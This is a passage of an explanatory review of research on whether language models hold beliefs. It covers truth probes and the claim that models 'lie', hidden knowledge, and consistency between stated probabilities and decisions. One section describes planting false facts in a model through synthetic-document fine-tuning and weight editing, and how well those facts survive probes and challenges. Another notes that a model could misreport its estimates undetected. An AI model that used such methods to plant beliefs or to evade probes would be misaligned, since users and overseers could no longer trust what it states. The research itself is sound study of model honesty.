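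Both kinds of problem appear when models write rhyming sentences in Chinese. *Phun-Bench* (2026) traces the errors of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 through their written reasoning. Sometimes the models lost track of which character came last or next to last, which is a difficulty with the task. At other times they put a character in the wrong rhyme group, which is a gap in their knowledge of sounds.

### Missing, separate or badly read out

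Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain "conflicting representations of the same idea", but contradictory answers alone don't establish this. If a model has a single, correct representation but makes random slips in 6 per cent of both the examples it writes and its judgments, it will contradict itself in 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 11 per cent of cases, which is the average they found. Both slip rates would have to be 20 per cent to produce GPT-4o's 32 per cent, so small slips are a less convincing explanation for that model. The contradictions are also not mostly random. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, 92 per cent of the runs matched the usual result for that test.

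In the ABAB example, GPT-4o probably didn't lack a representation of rhyme, because it could tell that its lines didn't rhyme. It more likely failed to use that information while writing, though nobody outside OpenAI can examine its hidden states. For the 32 concepts in the main tests, the only evidence is answers, which don't settle whether a model lacks the information or fails to use it.

A model could also use one representation to define a concept and another to classify examples of it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that general mechanisms coexist with cruder rules of thumb inside the same network, which would allow this. The definition may also be unstable. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), Claude Opus repeatedly defined a concept, looked for counterexamples and repaired the definition. The requirement that an expert must understand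 principles, and not just have knowledge, was added and dropped about four times per run. This suggests that the model was not simply reporting a fixed definition, although some change is expected when the task is to repair one.

One easy test would be to put the model's own definition into the prompt before asking it to apply the concept. If most of the errors disappeared, the model had probably failed to retrieve information it had stored. To separate the other explanations, researchers would have to intervene on the hidden states. They could change the vowel of "leet", as McLaughlin and colleagues did, and then ask the model to write a rhyme for it and, separately, to say whether it rhymes with "bet". If both answers changed, the two tasks would share a representation, and contradictions between them would suggest a problem in how that representation is read out. If only the written rhyme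 changed, even when researchers intervened at several strengths and layers, the judgment would probably depend on a separate representation.

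## Stating facts, including false facts trained into the model

When asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, a model may give "yes" a high probability while a probe on its hidden states favours "no". Across many factual questions, such probes tend to be slightly more accurate than the model's answers. Several researchers have compared this mismatch to deception, as if the model had the right answer inside and output a wrong one.

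### Why "the model is lying" doesn't follow

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined these disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used three sets of questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, cut down to one right and one wrong answer) and CREAK (true and false statements written by crowd workers). The probes were linear and used the last hidden state of the final layer. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

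| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, answers | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, answers | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

These averages don't show whether the probe ever gave a high probability to the right answer when the model gave a high probability to the wrong one. Suppose the model gives "yes", the wrong answer, a probability of 0.95 for the question about Sting (invented numbers). If the probe gives "no" a probability of 0.97, the two clearly conflict. If the probe gives "no" only 0.55, its answer still counts as correct but is little better than a guess.

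Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement between a probe and the model's answers. In "confabulation", the model's answer is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "deception", which they keep in quotation marks, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others, so the probe can do better overall just because there are more questions of the first kind.

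On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare. The probes' main advantage was calibration: the probabilities they assigned matched how often they were right. On SciQ, a weighted average of GPT-J's probabilities and the probe's was right 90.5 per cent of the time, more often than either alone, so each seems to contain information the other lacks.

Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. The models' answers on CREAK were no more accurate than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the results. A model that gives nearly the same answer to everything, as Villuri and colleagues' small Qwen model did with logical arguments, would make many confident errors without concealing anything. Something similar may have happened on BoolQ, where two models both scored exactly 61.8.

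The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Even a confident contradiction between a model's answer and its probe doesn't show that the model is lying, because lying involves an intention to mislead and the comparison doesn't measure intentions.

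### What early truth probes detected

The accusation of lying also assumes that the probe detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this on LLaMA 30B. They rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained on true and false statements about several subjects and tested on a subject left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. Accuracy on scientific facts was as follows (per cent):

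| Layer | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, other negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

For the last column, the training data included the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did little better than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, so less than 20 per cent of the time. The scores near 40 per cent suggest that the probes partly responded to negation but mostly tracked something else that correlates with truth in simple sentences. Laubrock found the same reversal in two base models, and post-training corrected it.

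Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If p is the probability the probe assigns to a sentence being true, training minimises

L = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that gives both sentences 0.5. A probe that gives the true sentence of every pair 0.98 and the false one 0.02 has a low loss, 0.0004. A probe that gives 0.98 to every sentence without "not" and 0.02 to every sentence with it has the same loss. In LLaMA 30B, the method mostly found the second kind. At the fourth layer from the end, the average probability was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one. Accuracy was 56.8 per cent, and the lowest possible score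 was 50. Burns and colleagues normalise the hidden states to prevent this outcome, but that didn't work here.

Better data would fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a more general problem. Researchers can label only settled facts, which also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and stated in textbooks. A probe that detected any of these properties would look like a truth probe. The consistency requirement doesn't exclude such probes either, because the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed, also equals 1.

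### Four criteria for a belief

A year later, the same two philosophers proposed what a probe for belief ought to find. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model is in a position to know. A state that only distinguishes long sentences from short ones fails, because length is no guide to truth.
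- Coherence: the state treats a sentence and its negation as opposites and treats two wordings of the same claim alike. The state that the early probes found in LLaMA fails, since it often marked a sentence and its negation the same way.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works for every subject. A direction that points towards truth for comparisons of numbers but towards falsehood for the locations of cities fails.
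- Use: the model draws on the state, in a way that suits a belief, when it produces its output. A state that tracks truth perfectly but has no effect on any later computation fails.

A probe's score gives the least evidence about the last criterion. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who makes good stock forecasts by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his beliefs, because he follows his own tips when he buys shares.

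Testing whether a model uses a representation requires steering or a similar intervention. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If an intervention shifts its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. Predictions are simple for grammar. If an intervention changes "people" from plural to singular in the hidden state, the model should favour "is" over "are". Predictions are harder for beliefs, because what a system does with a belief depends on the context. A model that is trying to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs.

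Herrmann and Levinstein already had some evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. A model might therefore track truth differently for different kinds of claims, with no single state for it. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for practical reasons, because a probe is useful only if it also works on claims that nobody has labelled.

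Some researchers think it is pointless to look for beliefs in a language model. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model can't believe anything because all it does is predict which words follow. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving that goal. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people still track the truth, at least in some areas, because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict words. This shows that a language model could have beliefs, but only experiments can show whether it does.

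### Facts a model ranks correctly but doesn't state

Early truth probes judged single statements, and a probe can recognise that an answer is wrong without the model having any information about the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compared all the candidate answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which the correct one gets the higher score:

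K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs),

where q is the question, a is a correct answer, ã is a plausible wrong one, and S is a way of scoring answers with the model. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. Internal scores may use the hidden states. If the best internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one, the model has "hidden knowledge".

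Gekhman and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B and the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates include two correct and four incorrect answers, which makes eight pairs:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
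| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model is more likely to produce "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but no wrong answer is less likely than "Volvo Buses". When the model checks each answer, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

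The full study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In every case, the best external method was asking the model to check an answer. When asked to check answers, the models could thus identify many correct ones that they failed to produce.

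For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Better selection can help only so much when the correct answer is missing from the samples. Taking the model's most likely next token at each step gave 21.2 per cent correct answers, and using the probe to choose from the 1,000 samples gave 23.7 per cent. If the missing correct answers had been added to the samples, the probe would have reached 32.0 per cent.

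A perfect K requires only that the answers be in the right order, which is less than the word "knows" suggests. The probe's score estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. In the Volvo example, it gave even "Volvo Buses" less than 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject all six answers. Some perfect rankings could also be luck, since with five wrong candidates a random order puts the added answer first one time in six. The 9 per cent is therefore the strongest evidence of knowledge where the samples contain many different wrong answers. The probe was also trained on labelled answers, while the external scores came from the models without such training. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that this training can account for a good part of a probe's advantage.

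Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, so they did not test coherence. The criterion of use is a bigger difficulty, because if a model never produces an answer in 1,000 attempts, whatever the probe detects has little influence on what the model says. The state might still affect how the model checks an answer or solves a related problem. But knowledge that is more thoroughly hidden is less like a belief.

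### Training a false fact into a model

With ordinary facts, it is hard to tell whether a probe has found what the model believes or what is true, because the two mostly coincide. A false belief would separate them, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that whoever controls the training data could in principle give a model terrible beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this deliberately. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, usually one at a time, and tested how deeply each had taken hold. The facts fall into four groups:

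| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| After the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of putting the facts into the model. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to "450°F" instead of "350°F". They split each description into many such replacements.

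The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, written as if the false fact were true. Slocum and colleagues then trained the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, and without a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

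To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks where the fact was relevant but not mentioned. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training included something false and that it should answer "according to what you actually believe". They also asked it to find the error in a text that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against the false fact over four turns. Claude judged whether each response matched the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses.

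They also trained truth probes on 200 questions of general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. A fact passed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true statement as false. The three methods compare as follows, leaving aside the egregious facts:

| Method | Model used the fact in related tasks | Fact survived challenges | Probe classified it as true |
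|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | usually | often not | usually |
| Mechanistic editing | seldom | seldom | seldom |
| Synthetic documents | usually | usually | usually |

The prompted models show why no single test is enough. They wrote code that set an oven to the wrong temperature, and the truth probe classified the false fact as true. But they often gave up the false fact when told to answer from first principles. Results were similar when the prompt told the model to pretend the fact was true. The model usually affirmed it on direct questions but not when told to scrutinise its reasoning. So a standard truth probe can classify a claim as true because the model is treating it as true in the current conversation, even if the model is only pretending.

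Mechanistic editing with AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others. AlphaEdit is built for short associations, such as a country and its capital, and long narrative facts don't fit that form well, so the result is weak evidence about how it handles simple facts.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied training documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as before, but it did much worse when it had to apply the fact in other contexts. A direct answer therefore does not reliably show whether the model will use the fact elsewhere. Unlike the variety of the documents, the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them made almost no difference.

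### Which facts resisted

The egregious facts were the hardest to implant. The model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems and to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to find the mistake in a text about gravity, it correctly picked out that law. The egregious facts also needed more varied training documents. For one of them, the share of answers that fitted the false fact fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the model was trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on each of 40,000. Repetition did no harm for the more plausible facts. The probability that the original model gave a false fact on multiple-choice questions explained about 60 per cent of the variance in most of the results.

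Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, before answering. The model's position changed during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the common advice for cakes, but it still answered 450°F. This may be because the false facts were well established, or because training seldom rewards a model for questioning what it treats as known.

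The strictest test looked for any linear difference between false and genuine facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probe correctly classified the subtle and egregious false facts, but it failed to detect any of the false facts dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it.

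Missing the later events is weak evidence. The true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and nothing in the model's training contradicted the false versions, so the model already treated them as plausible before any editing. The three earlier events are better evidence because the model's original training data supported the true version.

The model may still believe a fact that the probe detects. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and part of the probe's direction responded to how normal a text seemed. Another part responded to hypothetical scenarios. The true implanted facts were meant to keep the probe from just recognising synthetic training, and without them it caught more of the false facts from before the cutoff. The probe may have picked up traces of how the model learned a fact rather than doubt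 about it.

### Testing all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria together. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the hidden states and on the output of single attention heads. Large models separated true from false statements well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. The directions were consistent across subjects when the probes' training data were diverse. The results were most encouraging for single heads.

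The steering result connects the decoded state to behaviour, which the probes used by Gekhman and colleagues and by Slocum and colleagues cannot do. Steering would count as changing a belief only if the model's other answers and actions also changed in the way the statement's falsehood would imply. A reliable change in behaviour is not enough, because a push that makes a model say "true" more often, whatever the statement, also produces one.

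Moderate coherence is a more serious limit, since incoherence was what showed that the early probes were flawed. Uniformity also has to be interpreted carefully when it depends on varied training data. A probe trained on many subjects has to find a direction that works for all of them, but that direction could still track widespread agreement. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief under some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which identifies a mental state by what it does. Someone who thinks that belief also requires understanding, or contact with the world outside text, could accept all these results and still deny that models believe anything.

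### When "the model believes it" is justified

A model can answer correctly or confidently just because it has memorised a sentence. That explanation is unlikely if the model also uses the fact when writing code for an oven or estimating a budget, but a model prompted to play along can do the same. Challenging the fact helps to rule out playing along. It shouldn't be the deciding test, though, because a model that believes the fact may have good reason to give way. Being told that it recently learned something false is evidence, and a reasonable person who was told the same might begin to doubt too. Researchers should therefore also challenge the model on genuine facts of similar obscurity. If the implanted fact survives about as often as the genuine ones, it has passed, even if the model sometimes abandons it.

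Evidence from hidden states should come from a probe that was trained on statements about other subjects and still works on negated and reworded statements. Researchers also need to intervene on the state the probe finds and show that the model's answers and its indirect uses of the fact change together. Given all this evidence, it would be fair to say that the model believes what it states, at least in the functionalist sense.

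By this standard, a fact that exists only in a prompt doesn't qualify, and neither does an answer that a probe ranks first but the model never produces. The inverse cube law is a mixed case because the model relied on it in one task and rejected it in another. The best candidates are the plausible false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted with documents, especially the three earlier events that the strictest probe missed. The model usually kept to them in direct answers, related tasks and arguments.

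Fine-tuning changed the model's hidden states and its behaviour at once, so the match between the two doesn't show that one produces the other. An intervention such as Mendozza and Søgaard's steering could test whether the states produce the behaviour. In the model that learned cakes should be baked at 450°F, researchers could use statements about other subjects to find a direction for truth in the hidden states, then push the state for the implanted fact towards falsehood. If that state works as a belief, the model should answer 350°F when asked, use 350°F when it writes the oven's code, and give the same answers as before about gravity and golf.

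## Stating a probability and making the matching decision

Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria apply to states inside a network. Interpretationism, a view defended by the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, instead attributes beliefs on the basis of behaviour alone. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines it roughly: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. People meet this condition, but apples don't, because crediting an apple with wishes doesn't help explain why it falls. Dennett concluded that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes this line in discussing an AI agent that plans a Valentine's Day party.

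Someone who thinks it will probably rain takes an umbrella, postpones a picnic and turns down an even bet on dry weather. Attributing that belief to them helps an observer because it explains all three choices. Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in a blog post that being predictable isn't enough to count as having beliefs, since we can predict a clock perfectly without attributing any to it. Wilder also thinks that some standard of rationality is unavoidable, because sufficiently strange desires can make any behaviour fit any belief. For example, a person who leaves the umbrella at home may expect rain and want to get wet.

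### Internals or behaviour first?

An interpretationist could ignore hidden states altogether, but Friedman and Duede (2026) take a milder position in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model usually pick a candidate state and call it a belief if it has a set of features that beliefs have. Friedman and Duede object that other mental states can have the same features.

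Their main example is acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as settled for a practical purpose without necessarily believing it. An engineer designing a bridge might assume that every lorry will be overloaded. That assumption guides many calculations and fits with the engineer's other assumptions, but the engineer doesn't believe it. A similar state in a language model could influence its output across many subjects, and a probe might not distinguish it from a belief. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models may be a real example, since a standard truth probe classified a false claim as true even when the prompt had told the model to pretend.

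Comparing behaviour across contexts can distinguish belief from acceptance, because a belief changes mostly with the evidence, while an acceptance also changes with what is at stake. If the bridge were only a temporary footpath, the engineer might drop the assumption about lorries without learning anything new about them.

Friedman and Duede think that research on language models should begin with behaviour and then look for what produces it. They draw a parallel with neuroscience research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through an electric field. Researchers had studied this sense by applying signals to the whole fish. Observations of fish hunting then showed that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow, local ones. When researchers applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

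On the representational view, a belief is an internal state that has content and helps to cause behaviour, so behaviour is only evidence of it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) takes this view. In a passage that Friedman and Duede quote, Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is much less behavioural evidence for language models than for people, but reply that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". This access matters because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a look-up table and a reasoner can give the same answers to any finite set of questions.

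The example of acceptance shows that probing in a single context isn't enough, but it doesn't answer this reply, because researchers can also record hidden states while they vary the evidence and the stakes. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use already requires researchers to check how the model uses a hidden state. Both sides therefore need behavioural tests, even if they disagree about whether passing them is all there is to having a belief.

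### Betting against one's own forecast

A bet is an obvious test, because its value depends on a probability. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions had opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers then gave the models the market's probability and had them bet.

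Suppose a model estimates that an event has a 60 per cent probability, while the market price implies 75 per cent. A "yes" contract that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 75 cents but is worth 60 cents by the model's estimate. The model should therefore bet on "no", even though it puts the probability of the event above 50 per cent.

No model chose the side that fitted its stated probability more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models chose the opposite side more than half the time. Pal and colleagues gave the models two goals, one based on the amount of money and one on its logarithm, and the models mostly chose the same sides under both, so the bets weren't random. The researchers conclude that the models' actions were consistent with each other but not with their beliefs.

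The models may have bet on the outcome that seemed likely instead of the one that was underpriced. In the example, such a model would bet on "yes" under either goal. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly in artificial cases such as a fair coin toss, but a fair coin can't reveal this confusion because neither side is more likely. The market price is also evidence, so a sensible forecaster might move towards it. Moving part of the way, say from 60 to 70 per cent, would make the best bet smaller without reversing it. A model that adopted the market's 75 per cent would have no reason to prefer either side.

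Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should keep the answers it is most confident about. On a consistency scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 when its confidence was measured from token probabilities and 0.59 when it was estimated from repeated answers. The same behaviour can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which measure of confidence is taken as the model's belief.

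### What a decision shouldn't reveal

To say which decision is right for a given probability, a researcher has to know what the model is trying to achieve. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to test whether a model's decisions match its stated probabilities without knowing this. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate context, they gave it the same details and asked for a decision, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit the other.

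They compare the model with an agent that acts on its beliefs but not perfectly. Let x be the patient's details, and let θ be 1 if the patient has the illness and 0 if not. The agent's belief is P(θ | x), and u(a, θ) is the value it places on taking action a in state θ. It takes each action with a probability q_a, and it chooses these probabilities to maximise

Σ_a q_a Σ_θ P(θ | x) u(a, θ) − C(q).

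The first term is expected value. C is a penalty that can make the agent's choices partly random or keep them close to some default. Yamin and colleagues don't assume any particular u or C.

The patient's details enter this formula only through the belief. If the agent gives two patients the same probability of illness, it must treat them alike, apart from chance. So once we know the stated probability p, the decision should tell us nothing more about who is ill:

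Pr(θ = 1 | p, a) = Pr(θ = 1 | p).

In this invented example, each of three models gives 200 patients a 30 per cent probability of illness and treats 80 of them. Models A and B have the same patients but choose different ones to treat, while Model C has another group, in which more people are ill:

| | Ill among 80 treated | Ill among 120 untreated | Ill overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 (30%) | 36 (30%) | 30% |
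| Model B | 40 (50%) | 20 (17%) | 30% |
| Model C | 36 (45%) | 54 (45%) | 45% |

Model A passes. Model B's stated probability is right on average, but the model fails because it somehow treats the patients who are more likely to be ill. In the paper's words, such an agent must "know more than they say". The condition doesn't require the probability to be accurate. Model C's is too low, but the model passes because its decisions use no information that the probability leaves out.

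A model can fail this test without hiding anything. Suppose its working estimates for two patients are 26 and 34 per cent, and it rounds both to 30 when stating them. If it decides using the unrounded estimates and a treatment threshold of 30 per cent, it will treat only the second patient. Preferences can also cause a failure. A doctor may treat older patients more readily because the illness would harm them more. If the doctor's stated probabilities don't fully account for age, these decisions will contain extra information about who is ill. Yamin and colleagues count such a preference as part of the belief. If values could depend on the patient's details, any pattern of decisions would fit some set of values, so there would be nothing to test.

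### Choices that move with the probability

The first condition isn't enough, because a model that stated random numbers and made random decisions would also meet it. The second condition is that choices move in order with the stated probability. With two options, this just means that the model treats more often as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues gave the models three: diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer. Let d_a = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much more an action is worth if the patient is ill. For any two stated probabilities p < p′, the average of d over the model's choices must not fall:

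Σ_a q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ_a q_a(p′) d_a.

The next table, also invented, sets d at 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing:

| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Average of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.75 |

The share of deferrals rises and then falls, which is reasonable for an option that suits uncertain cases, but the average rises throughout. The researchers don't know the model's real values, so they search for a set of values that makes the average rise at every step. A model violates the condition only if the average falls somewhere under every set.

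Yamin and colleagues prove that, without knowing the agent's values, one can test only these two conditions from stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes. If both hold, the model is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some agent that believes the probabilities it states. But a model that always reported half of its real estimate would also pass, because halving loses no information and keeps the estimates in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that the tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

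### Four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues used real records for two settings, structural heart disease and diabetes. For the other two, children brought in with fever or crying, they drew cases from probability models that a paediatric expert had built. Each setting had 200 patients, and they repeated every query five times.

To measure how much the decisions revealed, they trained one predictor of illness on the stated probability alone and another on the probability and the decision. For Model B in the invented example, the mean squared error would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 without the decision and about 0.183 with it, a reduction of 13 per cent. The real reductions were as follows (per cent):

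| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 |

A separate statistical test detected some extra information in all 16 combinations of model and setting, but the reduction in error was reliably above zero in only eight. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, which is fair for three of the settings. For heart disease, however, even GPT-5 with high reasoning comes close to Model B, whose treated patients were three times as likely to be ill as its untreated patients.

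The near-zero results for diabetes also may not show that the models' probabilities guide their choices. A model that makes almost the same decision for everyone passes the first condition simply because its decisions reveal nothing. The second test gives this reading some support, because no model's choices in diabetes rose reliably with its stated probability. Across all 16 combinations, choices rose reliably in nine, were compatible with no fall in six, and showed a clear but tiny violation in one, Llama-4 Scout on fever.

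A model can match its decisions to its probabilities even if those probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Suppose it estimates that a quarter of patients smoke, that smokers have a 30 per cent risk and that non-smokers have a 10 per cent risk. The overall risk must then be 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 per cent, and an answer of 20 per cent would break the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues found sizeable errors of this kind in all the models they tested, and no model was consistently best. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that models' judgments deviate from these rules in systematic ways, much as people's do. Since people have beliefs despite these errors, incoherent probabilities alone don't rule out a model having them.

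### One number behind sixteen answers

The result of Yamin and colleagues' first test depends partly on how well a model puts its estimate into words. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use several answers rather than a single stated number. They treat the belief as a hidden quantity that every answer reflects imperfectly, infer it from some of the answers, and test whether it predicts the others. Wilder co-authored both studies.

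The study tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decided whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one player. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

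Each case came with 16 prompts about the same uncertain fact. Three asked how likely it was: as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, and as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Let z, between 0 and 1, be the model's degree of belief in one case. The chance that it says yes to decision prompt j is then given by

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z),

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) is the log of the odds. The two numbers α_j and β_j belong to the prompt and stay the same for every case. β_j has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely. The stated probability varies around z itself, which gives z its scale.

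Suppose a model tends to screen patients above a 20 per cent risk. If β is 2, it screens a patient with a z of 0.1 about 16 per cent of the time and one with a z of 0.3 about 75 per cent of the time. If β is 0.5, the figures are 40 and 57 per cent, so knowing the belief hardly helps to predict the decision. Smolin and Wilder found weak, noisy relationships like the one at a β of 0.5 in the less capable models, while strong models came closer to a sharp threshold.

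They fitted the equation on one set of cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood questions and predicted all 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, a version of AUC that also works for answers on a scale and gives 0.5 for guessing. The capable language models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker ones scored much less. An equation with two hidden numbers predicted the answers no better than an equation with one. For the best language models, predicting from the stated probability alone was over 90 per cent as successful as predicting from all the other answers together.

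Inferring z from many answers also seems to remove most of the violation that Yamin and colleagues found. Once z was known, the decisions of capable models contained little further information about the truth (less than 5 per cent in relative terms). The check isn't fully independent, because Smolin and Wilder computed z partly from the same decisions.

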